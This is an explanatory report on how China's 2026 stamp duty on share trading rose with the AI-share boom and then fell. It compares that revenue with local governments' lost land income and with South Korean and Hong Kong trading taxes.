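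The government did not need the duty to meet its forecast for tax revenue. It had expected growth of 2.9% in 2026, according to *详解前8月全国财政数据* (2026), an analysis by 第一财经, Yicai's Chinese edition. Actual growth was 6.6%, and would have been 5.9% without the duty.

Four larger taxes each added more money than the duty did. The increases below are calculated from the ministry's totals and growth rates.

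| January to August 2026 | Revenue, billion yuan | Change | Change, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic value-added tax | 5,018 | +5.9% | +280 |
| Corporate income tax | 3,379 | +7.3% | +230 |
| Personal income tax | 1,208 | +14.5% | +153 |
| Value-added and consumption tax on imports | 1,326 | +12.6% | +148 |
| Duty on share sales | 216 | +82% | +97 |
| Deed tax and land appreciation tax | 515 | −14% | −83 |

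The last row combines deed tax, which property buyers pay, and land appreciation tax, which sellers pay on their gains. Revenue from these two taxes fell by almost as much as revenue from the duty on share sales rose.

The duty contributed more to growth in tax revenue in 2025, when other taxes were weak. Total tax revenue rose by only 0.02%, or about 2 billion yuan, in January to August that year, while revenue from the duty rose by 53 billion. Without that increase, tax revenue would have fallen by 0.4%.

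### Why local governments get none of it

Until the end of 2015, the central government kept 97% of the duty and local authorities received 3%. The central government has taken all of it since 1 January 2016, a change the State Council announced the day before in *Stamp duties from securities trading to belong to central finance* (2015).

The duty therefore matters more to the central government than to the budget as a whole. Central revenue rose from 6.43 trillion yuan in January to August 2025 (Xinhua, *China's fiscal revenue up 0.3% in first 8 months*, 2025) to 7.01 trillion in the same months of 2026. The duty made up 3.1% of the 2026 figure, and growth in the duty accounted for about a sixth of the increase.

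Local governments gave up little in 2016, when they lost their 3% share of the duty. That share would have been 6.5 billion yuan for January to August 2026. Even Shanghai, home to the larger of the two main exchanges by market value, had received only a small sum. Shine's *Tax revenue surges 22%* (2016) gives the city's tax collections for 2015 with and without stamp duty, and the difference is about 131 billion yuan. If all of that came from share sales, the city's 3% was about 4 billion yuan.

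Local governments keep half of value-added tax, a split that a State Council notice confirmed in 2019. Their budgets gain directly when factories and service companies sell more, but not when investors sell more shares.

Local governments keep the stamp tax on contracts and other documents, but revenue from it barely grew. In Fujian, a coastal province, it rose 2% in January to July 2026, according to the provincial finance department's accounts (福建省财政厅, *2026年1—7月全省财政预算执行情况*, 2026). National receipts from the duty on share sales almost doubled over the same months.

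### The loss of land-sale income

Local governments earn money by selling the right to use state-owned land, mostly to property developers. This income goes into a separate budget for government funds and so does not count as general public budget revenue. From January to August 2026 it fell 28.6% to 1.375 trillion yuan, which implies:

1,375 ÷ (1 − 0.286) = 1,926 billion yuan a year earlier

1,926 − 1,375 = 551 billion yuan lost

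The loss was more than five times the increase in revenue from the duty on share sales. Even all 216 billion yuan of that revenue would have replaced only 39% of the loss.

Local governments could not have spent all of that 551 billion as they liked, because they use some land income to compensate previous occupants and prepare sites. Those costs fall when they sell less land, but 第一财经 still concludes that the decline left local governments with less money and put more strain on their budgets.

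The central government can help local governments by passing on some of its revenue, as it already does on a large scale. From January to August, it collected 7.01 trillion yuan through the general public budget and spent 2.82 trillion itself, while local governments collected 8.65 trillion and spent 15.33 trillion. Central transfers cover most of the local gap of 6.68 trillion yuan.

The central government can pass revenue from the duty on share sales to local governments through transfers, but the duty is a small part of the money available. Passing on the whole 97 billion yuan increase would have replaced 18% of the lost land income. The duty is not earmarked for transfers, and the provinces that lost the most land income have no special claim on it.

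Land sales were still weak in the autumn. They fell 25.8% from January to October, a slightly smaller decline than before but far worse than the government had expected at the start of the year (陈, 2026, *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据*).

### Other taxes that rose with the market

Personal income tax gained more from the share boom than any other tax except the stamp duty itself. China does not tax individuals on ordinary gains from A-shares, but Caixin reported in September that the stock market had driven fast growth in income tax since late 2024, and that sales of restricted shares accounted for much of it.

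Most restricted shares belong to founders and early investors, who held them when the company listed and cannot sell them until a lock-up period ends. Sellers owe 20% of their gain in income tax. A founder who paid 100,000 yuan for such shares and sells them for 1 million owes 180,000 yuan in income tax and 500 yuan in stamp duty.

Huang Lixin, who heads the State Taxation Administration's research institute, said that the active capital market contributed nearly half of the growth in personal income tax from January to May. 刘 (2026), in *今年前5个月全国个税收入同比增长12%*, reports Huang's breakdown:

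- Tax on gains from restricted shares rose 96.2%.
- Tax on interest and dividends rose 17.9%.
- Tax on sales of company stakes rose 10.2%.
- Tax on employees' share awards also rose, as more of them exercised their options.

Wang Shiyu, the administration's chief auditor, gave a similar estimate for the first six months, attributing nearly half of the growth in personal income tax to "capital" income, Yicai reported. The tax grew by about 104 billion yuan, so capital income added around 50 billion. That extra revenue helped make personal income tax the country's third-largest tax, ahead of consumption tax, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Individual Income Tax Revenue Climbs on Stock Rally and Sector Recovery* (2026).

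That 50 billion is a rough measure of the stock market's effect. Capital income includes bank interest and sales of stakes in unlisted companies, which may have little to do with share prices. The estimate also probably leaves out higher pay in finance, because Huang counted income tax from people working in that industry separately. That tax rose 23.5% in January to May.

Personal income tax grew by 153 billion yuan over the eight months. If capital income still supplied nearly half of that growth, it contributed about 75 billion, but the proportion had probably fallen. Growth in tax on restricted shares dropped from 97.6% in the first half to 59.7% for January to August (陈, 2026, *前8个月限售股转让所得个税增长59.7%*). That drop means receipts in July and August were lower than a year earlier, unless those two months of 2025 brought in almost two-thirds as much as the first half of that year.

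Tighter enforcement also raised income tax. In the first half, the authorities collected about 34 billion yuan in back taxes and late-payment charges on income from abroad. Xinhua's *China wraps up offshore trust tax transition* (2026) reports that people with offshore trusts paid more than 120 billion yuan of tax in October, after new rules gave them 90 days to declare their earnings. *China's Fiscal Revenue Returns to Growth, but Spending Remains Weak* (Cheng, 2026) reports that personal income tax rose 89.5% that month. That implies an increase of about 140 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the trusts rather than mainland share trading.

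The government also closed a gap in the tax on restricted shares. Some companies had issued free bonus shares after a lock-up ended, and owners could sell these without paying income tax. An owner who received one bonus share for each share held could sell half of the total tax-free. Income tax now applies to sales of bonus shares registered from 28 August 2026, Yicai reported. The change came too late to affect the figures for January to August.

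Brokers also paid more corporate income tax and value-added tax. Tax revenue from the securities industry rose 65.6% in the eight months, but 陈 does not give the amount. Adding it to the duty might also count some money twice, because the industry's total may include duty that the clearing house withholds for investors. As a rough guide, listed brokers' profits grew by about 51 billion yuan in the first half, which implies up to 17 billion of extra tax at the standard corporate rate of 25%.

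Altogether, the market probably added between 165 and 190 billion yuan to tax revenue from January to August, a little over a fifth of the total increase. This consists of 97 billion from the duty, 50 to 75 billion from personal income tax and up to 17 billion from brokers.

Local governments do receive some of this money, because they keep 40% of personal income tax. In Fujian, local revenue from that tax rose 8.6% in January to July, or about 0.7 billion yuan, and the finance department attributes the rise to the capital market and higher household incomes. Over the same months, the province's revenue from deed tax fell 25.2% and from land appreciation tax 21.8%, a combined loss of about 4.3 billion yuan.

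### Did the market hide a weaker budget?

In *China's Fiscal Revenue Surges as State Spending Stagnates* (August 2026), Caixin reporter Cheng Siwei argued that tax from a busy stock market was masking sluggish government spending and a long property slump. Cheng reported that general public budget revenue rose 11.7% in July, the fastest monthly growth since late 2024, while spending rose only 0.5%. By the end of July the government had spent 54.3% of its budget for the year, the second-lowest share at that point in five years.

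The accounts for January to August support the part of this argument about spending and property. Local governments' spending from the general public budget rose 0.3%, but their spending from government funds, which depends heavily on land sales, fell 11.3%. Taken together, the two fell by about 576 billion yuan, or 2.8%. General public budget spending also fell in several areas connected with construction:

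| January to August 2026 | Change in spending |
|---|---|
| Environmental protection | −12.3% |
| Farming, forestry and water | −6.0% |
| Urban and rural communities | −3.0% |
| Transport | −2.9% |

Spending on health rose 9.2% and spending on social security and employment rose 6.5%, so spending was not weak in every area. 第一财经 attributes much of the rise in health spending to new childcare subsidies.

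The stock market hid less of the problem than Cheng suggests, because almost four-fifths of the increase in tax revenue had other causes. China calculates taxes on current prices, so higher factory prices, which were up 3.8% on the year in August, raised value-added tax revenue even where output did not grow. Strong demand for computing equipment lifted electronics companies' profits and therefore corporate income tax revenue. This extra income tax comes from the AI boom, but from companies' sales rather than trading in their shares.

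Looking at only one budget is even more misleading. General public budget revenue rose by about 845 billion yuan, or 5.7%, but revenue from government funds fell by about 502 billion yuan, so combined revenue rose by only 2%.

### An unstable source

Receipts from the duty rise and fall with the market, and the government has also changed the rate. The table uses monthly averages because the periods differ in length. The last column shows what each period's sales would have raised at today's rate of 0.05%.

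| Period | Rate | Duty, billion yuan | Monthly average | Monthly average at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2015 | 0.1% | 138 | 23.0 | 11.5 |
| January to November 2020 | 0.1% | 172.8 | 15.7 | 7.9 |
| January to August 2021 | 0.1% | 199 | 24.9 | 12.4 |
| January to August 2022 | 0.1% | 206.9 | 25.9 | 12.9 |
| Full year 2023 | 0.1%, then 0.05% | 180.1 | 15.0 | not comparable |
| Full year 2024 | 0.05% | 129 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
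| Full year 2025 | 0.05% | 203.5 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| January to August 2026 | 0.05% | 216.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

The 2015 figure is an estimate by the data provider Wind, and *Stamp duty revenues hit a record high* (Wu, 2015) reported it as a record for any half-year. The 2020 figure comes from *China Pocketed USD26.4 Billion From Stock Trading Tax* (Liao, 2020). Xinhua's *China's stamp tax revenue up in January-August* (2022) gives the 2022 figure and the growth rate used to calculate the 2021 figure. The 2023 total comes from Statista's *Revenue from stamp duty on securities transactions in China* (2024). GMT8 Press' *Securities transaction stamp duty to increase by 57.8% in 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 total and the growth rate used to calculate the 2024 total.

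Receipts for January to August fell by more than two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, from 206.9 billion yuan to about 65 billion. The 2023 rate cut alone would have halved them to 103 billion, and the rest of the fall came from reduced trading.

Investors sold a little over twice as much stock by value in January to August 2026 as in the same months of 2022, but the treasury collected only 4% more stamp duty because the rate was lower. The 206.9 billion yuan collected in the 2022 period came from share sales of about 207 trillion yuan. The 216.0 billion yuan collected in the 2026 period implies sales of about 432 trillion, close to the reported turnover of 427 trillion.

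The duty raised 66.5 billion yuan in January and February 2021, according to Caixin Global's *China Reaps Record Gain From Tax on Stock Trades* (2021). In the same two months of 2026 it raised 49.9 billion yuan, a quarter less, even though trading was about 50% higher.

The duty's share of government revenue has also been higher than it was in 2026. It made up 1.5% of general public budget revenue in January to August 2022, compared with 1.4% in 2026. In the first half of 2015, it came to about 2% of the government revenue that Wu reports.

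China's budget is big enough to absorb large swings in this tax. If monthly receipts fell from the early 2026 average of 27.0 billion yuan to the 2024 average of 10.7 billion, the central government would lose about 195 billion yuan a year. That is 1.1% of the tax revenue China collected in 2025, and about a third of the land-sale revenue that local governments lost in eight months of 2026.

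## What happened to the revenue when AI shares fell?

Receipts from the duty on share sales fell below their 2025 level in September 2026, and October's were a third lower than a year earlier. AI shares had begun to fall in July, but investors kept trading heavily for several weeks, so revenue did not drop until trading did.

### AI shares fell first

The CSI 300 peaked on 22 June and the STAR 50 in mid-July. In July, the STAR 50 lost 25.9% and ChiNext 23.0%, the two largest falls among the markets compared in 金融界's *科创板7月暴跌26%全球垫底* (2026). The CSI 300 lost 9.6%, its biggest monthly decline since January 2016, International Business Times reported. The Shanghai Composite fell only 6.4%, according to 杜's *A股7月收官！双创指数本月跌幅超20%* (2026).

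The difference comes from what each index holds. Of 5,534 A-shares, 431 fell more than 40% in July, 185 of them in electronics, according to 第一财经's *7月431只A股跌超40%* (2026). The average electronics share lost 31.6%. GigaDevice, whose price had almost quadrupled in the first half of the year, lost 53.6%. Coal shares meanwhile gained 14.3% and bank shares 11.6%.

In the autumn the fall spread to the rest of the market. On 22 October the CSI 300 closed at 4,036.30, 20.2% below its June high, according to EconoTimes' *China’s Stock Slide Puts Earnings Forecasts Under Pressure* (2026). That put it in a bear market, usually defined as a fall of at least 20% from a peak. By the end of the month it had fallen for a record 12 weeks in a row. Its 8.5% decline in October was smaller than July's, although EconoTimes' *China’s CSI 300 Posts Record 12-Week Losing Streak in October* (2026) calls it the sharpest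 since early 2016.

By then mainland shares had lost $2.4 trillion in value since a high in May, according to a Bloomberg estimate in EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China’s Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026). That is about 16 trillion yuan, or roughly an eighth of what all A-shares were worth at the end of June. The STAR 50 had fallen 40% in less than four months, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion*. Later closing levels imply that the index ended October about 47% below its end-of-June level.

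### What analysts blamed

Most explanations for the fall began with doubts about AI profits. 第一财经 reported that investors had rewarded companies for spending more on data centres, but in July began to ask when that spending would pay off. They also worried that companies abroad were building too much computing capacity, which would hurt the Chinese companies supplying the parts.

US restrictions threatened those suppliers more directly. In July the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots. The US government was also moving to ban Chinese optical parts from American data centres. By late October, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink were about 60% below their peaks, and the robot maker Unitree had lost almost half its value since listing in August.

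Analysts also pointed to high interest rates abroad. Ten-year US government bonds yielded nearly 5% in late October, and oil at more than $111 a barrel added to fears of inflation. Higher rates do the most harm to shares in companies whose profits are expected far in the future. A profit of 100 yuan due in ten years is worth 68 yuan today at an interest rate of 4%, but 61 yuan at 5%. The STAR 50 was vulnerable because it still traded at about 100 times its companies' annual earnings, down from nearly 250 at the peak.

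This explanation is weaker for mainland shares than for American ones. China's ten-year government bonds yielded only 1.71% at the end of July, according to 第一财经's *A股7月收官* (2026), and capital controls make it harder for Chinese savers to buy American bonds instead.

Weak demand in China was another common explanation. Retail sales grew only 1.1% in the year to September, and Yadav (2026), in *China Stock Market Crash Wipes Out ₹329 Lakh Crore*, also cited the property slump. Weak demand fits October better than July, because shares in liquor makers, which depend on Chinese consumers, rose 11.6% in July.

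第一财经 attributes the steepness of the July fall, which none of these causes explains, to crowding. At the end of June, actively managed share funds had 60% of their holdings in electronics and communications, so when they all wanted to sell, few large investors were left to buy. Investors who had borrowed to buy shares were selling too, and margin loans shrank by 408 billion yuan in July, according to 东方财富网's *11月收官！A股当月深“V” 9只股翻倍* (2026).

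### A rebound in late November

Prices kept falling for most of November, then jumped on the last two trading days of the month. On 27 November the State Council called for more state support for the market, and the STAR 50 and ChiNext each had their third-largest one-day gain on record, 金融界 reported. The STAR 50 finished the month up 22.5%, while the Shanghai Composite gained only 2.1%.

In *A股放量回升，科创50指数站上60日线* (李, 2026), fund manager Pan Jun said a lasting recovery would depend on whether turnover stayed high and leading technology shares kept rising. But on 4 December, ChiNext fell 4.5% and more than 5,000 shares declined, according to 东方财富网.

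By then the two technology indexes had moved far apart. The STAR 50, which holds many chip makers, ended November up 5.8% since the start of the year. ChiNext closed at 2,354 points on 4 December, according to 中金在线. That was 46% lower than at the end of June and about a quarter lower than at the start of the year.

### Trading shrank by almost two-thirds

Turnover in Shanghai and Shenzhen set a record of 3.94 trillion yuan on 14 January, or about 3.99 trillion with Beijing included. It was 1.41 trillion on 29 September, the lowest since July 2025 and 64% below the record, according to 香港商報's *A股較年初高峰時縮量逾六成* (2026). 金融界 reported turnover of 1.31 trillion on 19 November.

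| Day in 2026 | Turnover, trillion yuan | Duty at 0.05%, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| 29 September | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 19 November | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| 30 November | 2.35 | 1.17 |
| 3 December | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 4 December | 2.04 | 1.02 |

The last three rows include the Beijing exchange.

Turnover on 29 September exaggerates the decline, because that was the second-last trading day before a week-long national holiday and many investors stay out of the market just before the break. But receipts for September and October together imply average turnover of about 1.85 trillion yuan a day, down from 3.11 trillion in June.

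### Receipts for September and October

The running total for the duty on share sales was 239.1 billion yuan at the end of September, up 65.1% from a year earlier. By the end of October it was 251.1 billion, up 54.1%, according to 财政部 (2026), the finance ministry's release of 20 November. The table breaks these totals down by month.

| Duty on share sales, billion yuan | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
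| January to August | 118.7 | 216.0 | +82% |
| September | 26.1 | 23.1 | −11.5% |
| October | 18.1 | 12.0 | −34% |
| January to October | 162.9 | 251.1 | +54.1% |

Stamp duty on share sales raised 12.0 billion yuan in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year and less than half the average of 27.0 billion for the first eight months. The holiday accounts for part of that gap, because October had only 17 trading days. Revenue also fell from a year earlier, but neither the holiday nor payment timing explains that fall, because both Octobers had 17 trading days and in both years the duty on the last week's sales was not due until November.

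Lower share prices reduced the duty, but investors must also have sold far fewer shares. If they had sold as many shares a day in October as in June, and every share had lost 40% of its value, turnover would have been about 1.87 trillion yuan a day. October's receipts imply only 1.4 to 1.6 trillion, depending on how many days' sales they cover, and most shares had fallen by much less than 40%.

At the end of August, receipts were 97 billion yuan higher than in the same period of 2025, and September and October together reduced that gap by only 9 billion. This had little effect on the budget, since total tax revenue for January to October was 16.26 trillion yuan, up 6%.

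### What a record year requires

The most the duty has raised in one year is 275.9 billion yuan, in 2022, when the rate was twice as high. To pass that, November and December 2026 must bring in:

275.9 − 251.1 = 24.8 billion yuan

That is 12.4 billion yuan a month, slightly more than October's receipts. But the two months have 44 trading days, so turnover needs to average only about 1.13 trillion yuan a day. Turnover was higher than that even in the quiet session of 19 November.

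| Average turnover in November and December, trillion yuan a day | Duty in the two months, billion yuan | Total for 2026, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 24.8 | 275.9, equal to the record |
| 1.31, as on 19 November | 28.8 | 279.9 |
| 1.85, as in September and October | 40.7 | 291.8 |

A record is therefore very likely even if revenue does not recover, unless trading almost stops in December. At the pace of 19 November, receipts for the last two months of 2026 would be 29% lower than the 40.5 billion yuan collected in the same months of 2025.

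### South Korea's 401%

South Korea seems to show the opposite pattern. Its tax on share trades, which sellers pay as in China, reportedly raised 401% more in July than a year earlier. Yet the country's KOSPI index fell 22.2% that month, and 金融界 reported that the falls repeatedly triggered automatic halts in trading. The obvious explanation is that investors who sell in a panic still owe the tax.

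Even if the figure is right, the panic probably explains little of it. South Korean brokers and the securities depository pay each month's tax by the 10th of the next month, so the money that arrived in July came mainly from sales in June, before the plunge.

Share prices were also still much higher than in January, so each share sold brought in more tax. The KOSPI roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, and even after losing 22% it was more than 50% above its level at the start of the year.

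South Korea had also raised its rates. On 1 January 2026 the securities transaction tax went from zero to 0.05% on the main KOSPI market, where a separate 0.15% levy for rural areas also applies, and from 0.15% to 0.20% on the smaller KOSDAQ market. Suppose investors sell 200 trillion won of shares on KOSPI and 100 trillion on KOSDAQ:

- **At the 2025 rates**, the tax raises 0.15 trillion won, all of it from KOSDAQ.
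- **At the 2026 rates**, it raises 0.1 trillion from KOSPI and 0.2 trillion from KOSDAQ, or 0.3 trillion in all.

In this example, revenue doubles with no change in trading. If the 401% leaves out the rural levy, turnover would have needed to rise to only two and a half times its earlier level to produce the rest of the increase. August's receipts, which came mainly from July's sales, would better show how a crash affects the tax.

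### Hong Kong

Hong Kong charges the buyer and the seller 0.1% each in stamp duty, so the tax on each trade is four times the mainland's. Share turnover there averaged HK$283 billion a day in the first half of 2026, up 13%, and reached a record HK$319.1 billion in June, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong's stock market hits new turnover record in June* (2026). Hong Kong share prices fell 11% over the same six months.

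If all that trading had been taxable, the duty would have come to about HK$67 billion for the half-year. The real figure was lower because exchange-traded funds and many derivatives are exempt. *Hong Kong's bull market in stocks fills coffers* (Ao, 2025) calculated duty of HK$29.7 billion for January to May 2025, about 60% of what full taxation of turnover would have raised. The same proportion would give roughly HK$40 billion for the first half of 2026.

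Hong Kong's revenue from the duty probably grew by less than the 13% rise in turnover. Trading in exchange-traded products, which include the exempt funds, rose 32%, so trading in ordinary shares must have grown more slowly than the total. Hong Kong is still a better example than South Korea of revenue rising while prices fall, because its duty rates did not change.

Slower trading also hurts Hong Kong's budget more than the mainland's. Stamp duty on shares supplied 9.3% of the Hong Kong government's revenue in the year to March 2025, compared with 1.3% of mainland China's general public budget revenue in January to October 2026. If Hong Kong's receipts from the duty fell by a third, as the mainland's did in October, its government would lose about 3% of its revenue.

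### When a falling market raises the tax

When share prices fall, revenue falls too unless investors sell enough additional shares to make up for it. They must sell 25% more shares to produce the same duty after a 20% fall in prices, and 67% more after a 40% fall.

That can happen early in a decline, while many people still want to trade. Some investors sell out of fear, others move their money into different industries, and bargain hunters buy. Borrowers may be forced to sell. An investor with 100,000 yuan of savings and a loan of the same size can hold 200,000 yuan of shares. If the shares lose 30%, they are worth 140,000 yuan, or 140% of the loan, which is around the level at which brokers usually issue a warning. If the investor then sells everything, the duty is 70 yuan, which the treasury would not have received that day in a calm market.

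Forced sales added little to the mainland's duty directly, however. The 408 billion yuan drop in margin loans in July was less than 1% of the month's turnover, so most of the trading must have come from investors who chose to trade. Turnover was only about 5% lower in July than in June despite the plunge in AI shares, partly because July had two more trading days. The fall in prices did not raise that month's duty or reduce it much.

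Revenue from the tax falls once investors lose interest in trading. After months of losses, shares are worth less, investors who borrow have less money to trade with, and some owners would rather wait than sell at a loss. On the mainland, this had begun by August and was clear in October, when both share prices and the number of shares sold were well below their June levels.

A sudden drop in share prices can still bring sellers back for a day. When ChiNext fell 4.5% on 4 December, turnover rose 24%, adding about 0.2 billion yuan to that day's duty.
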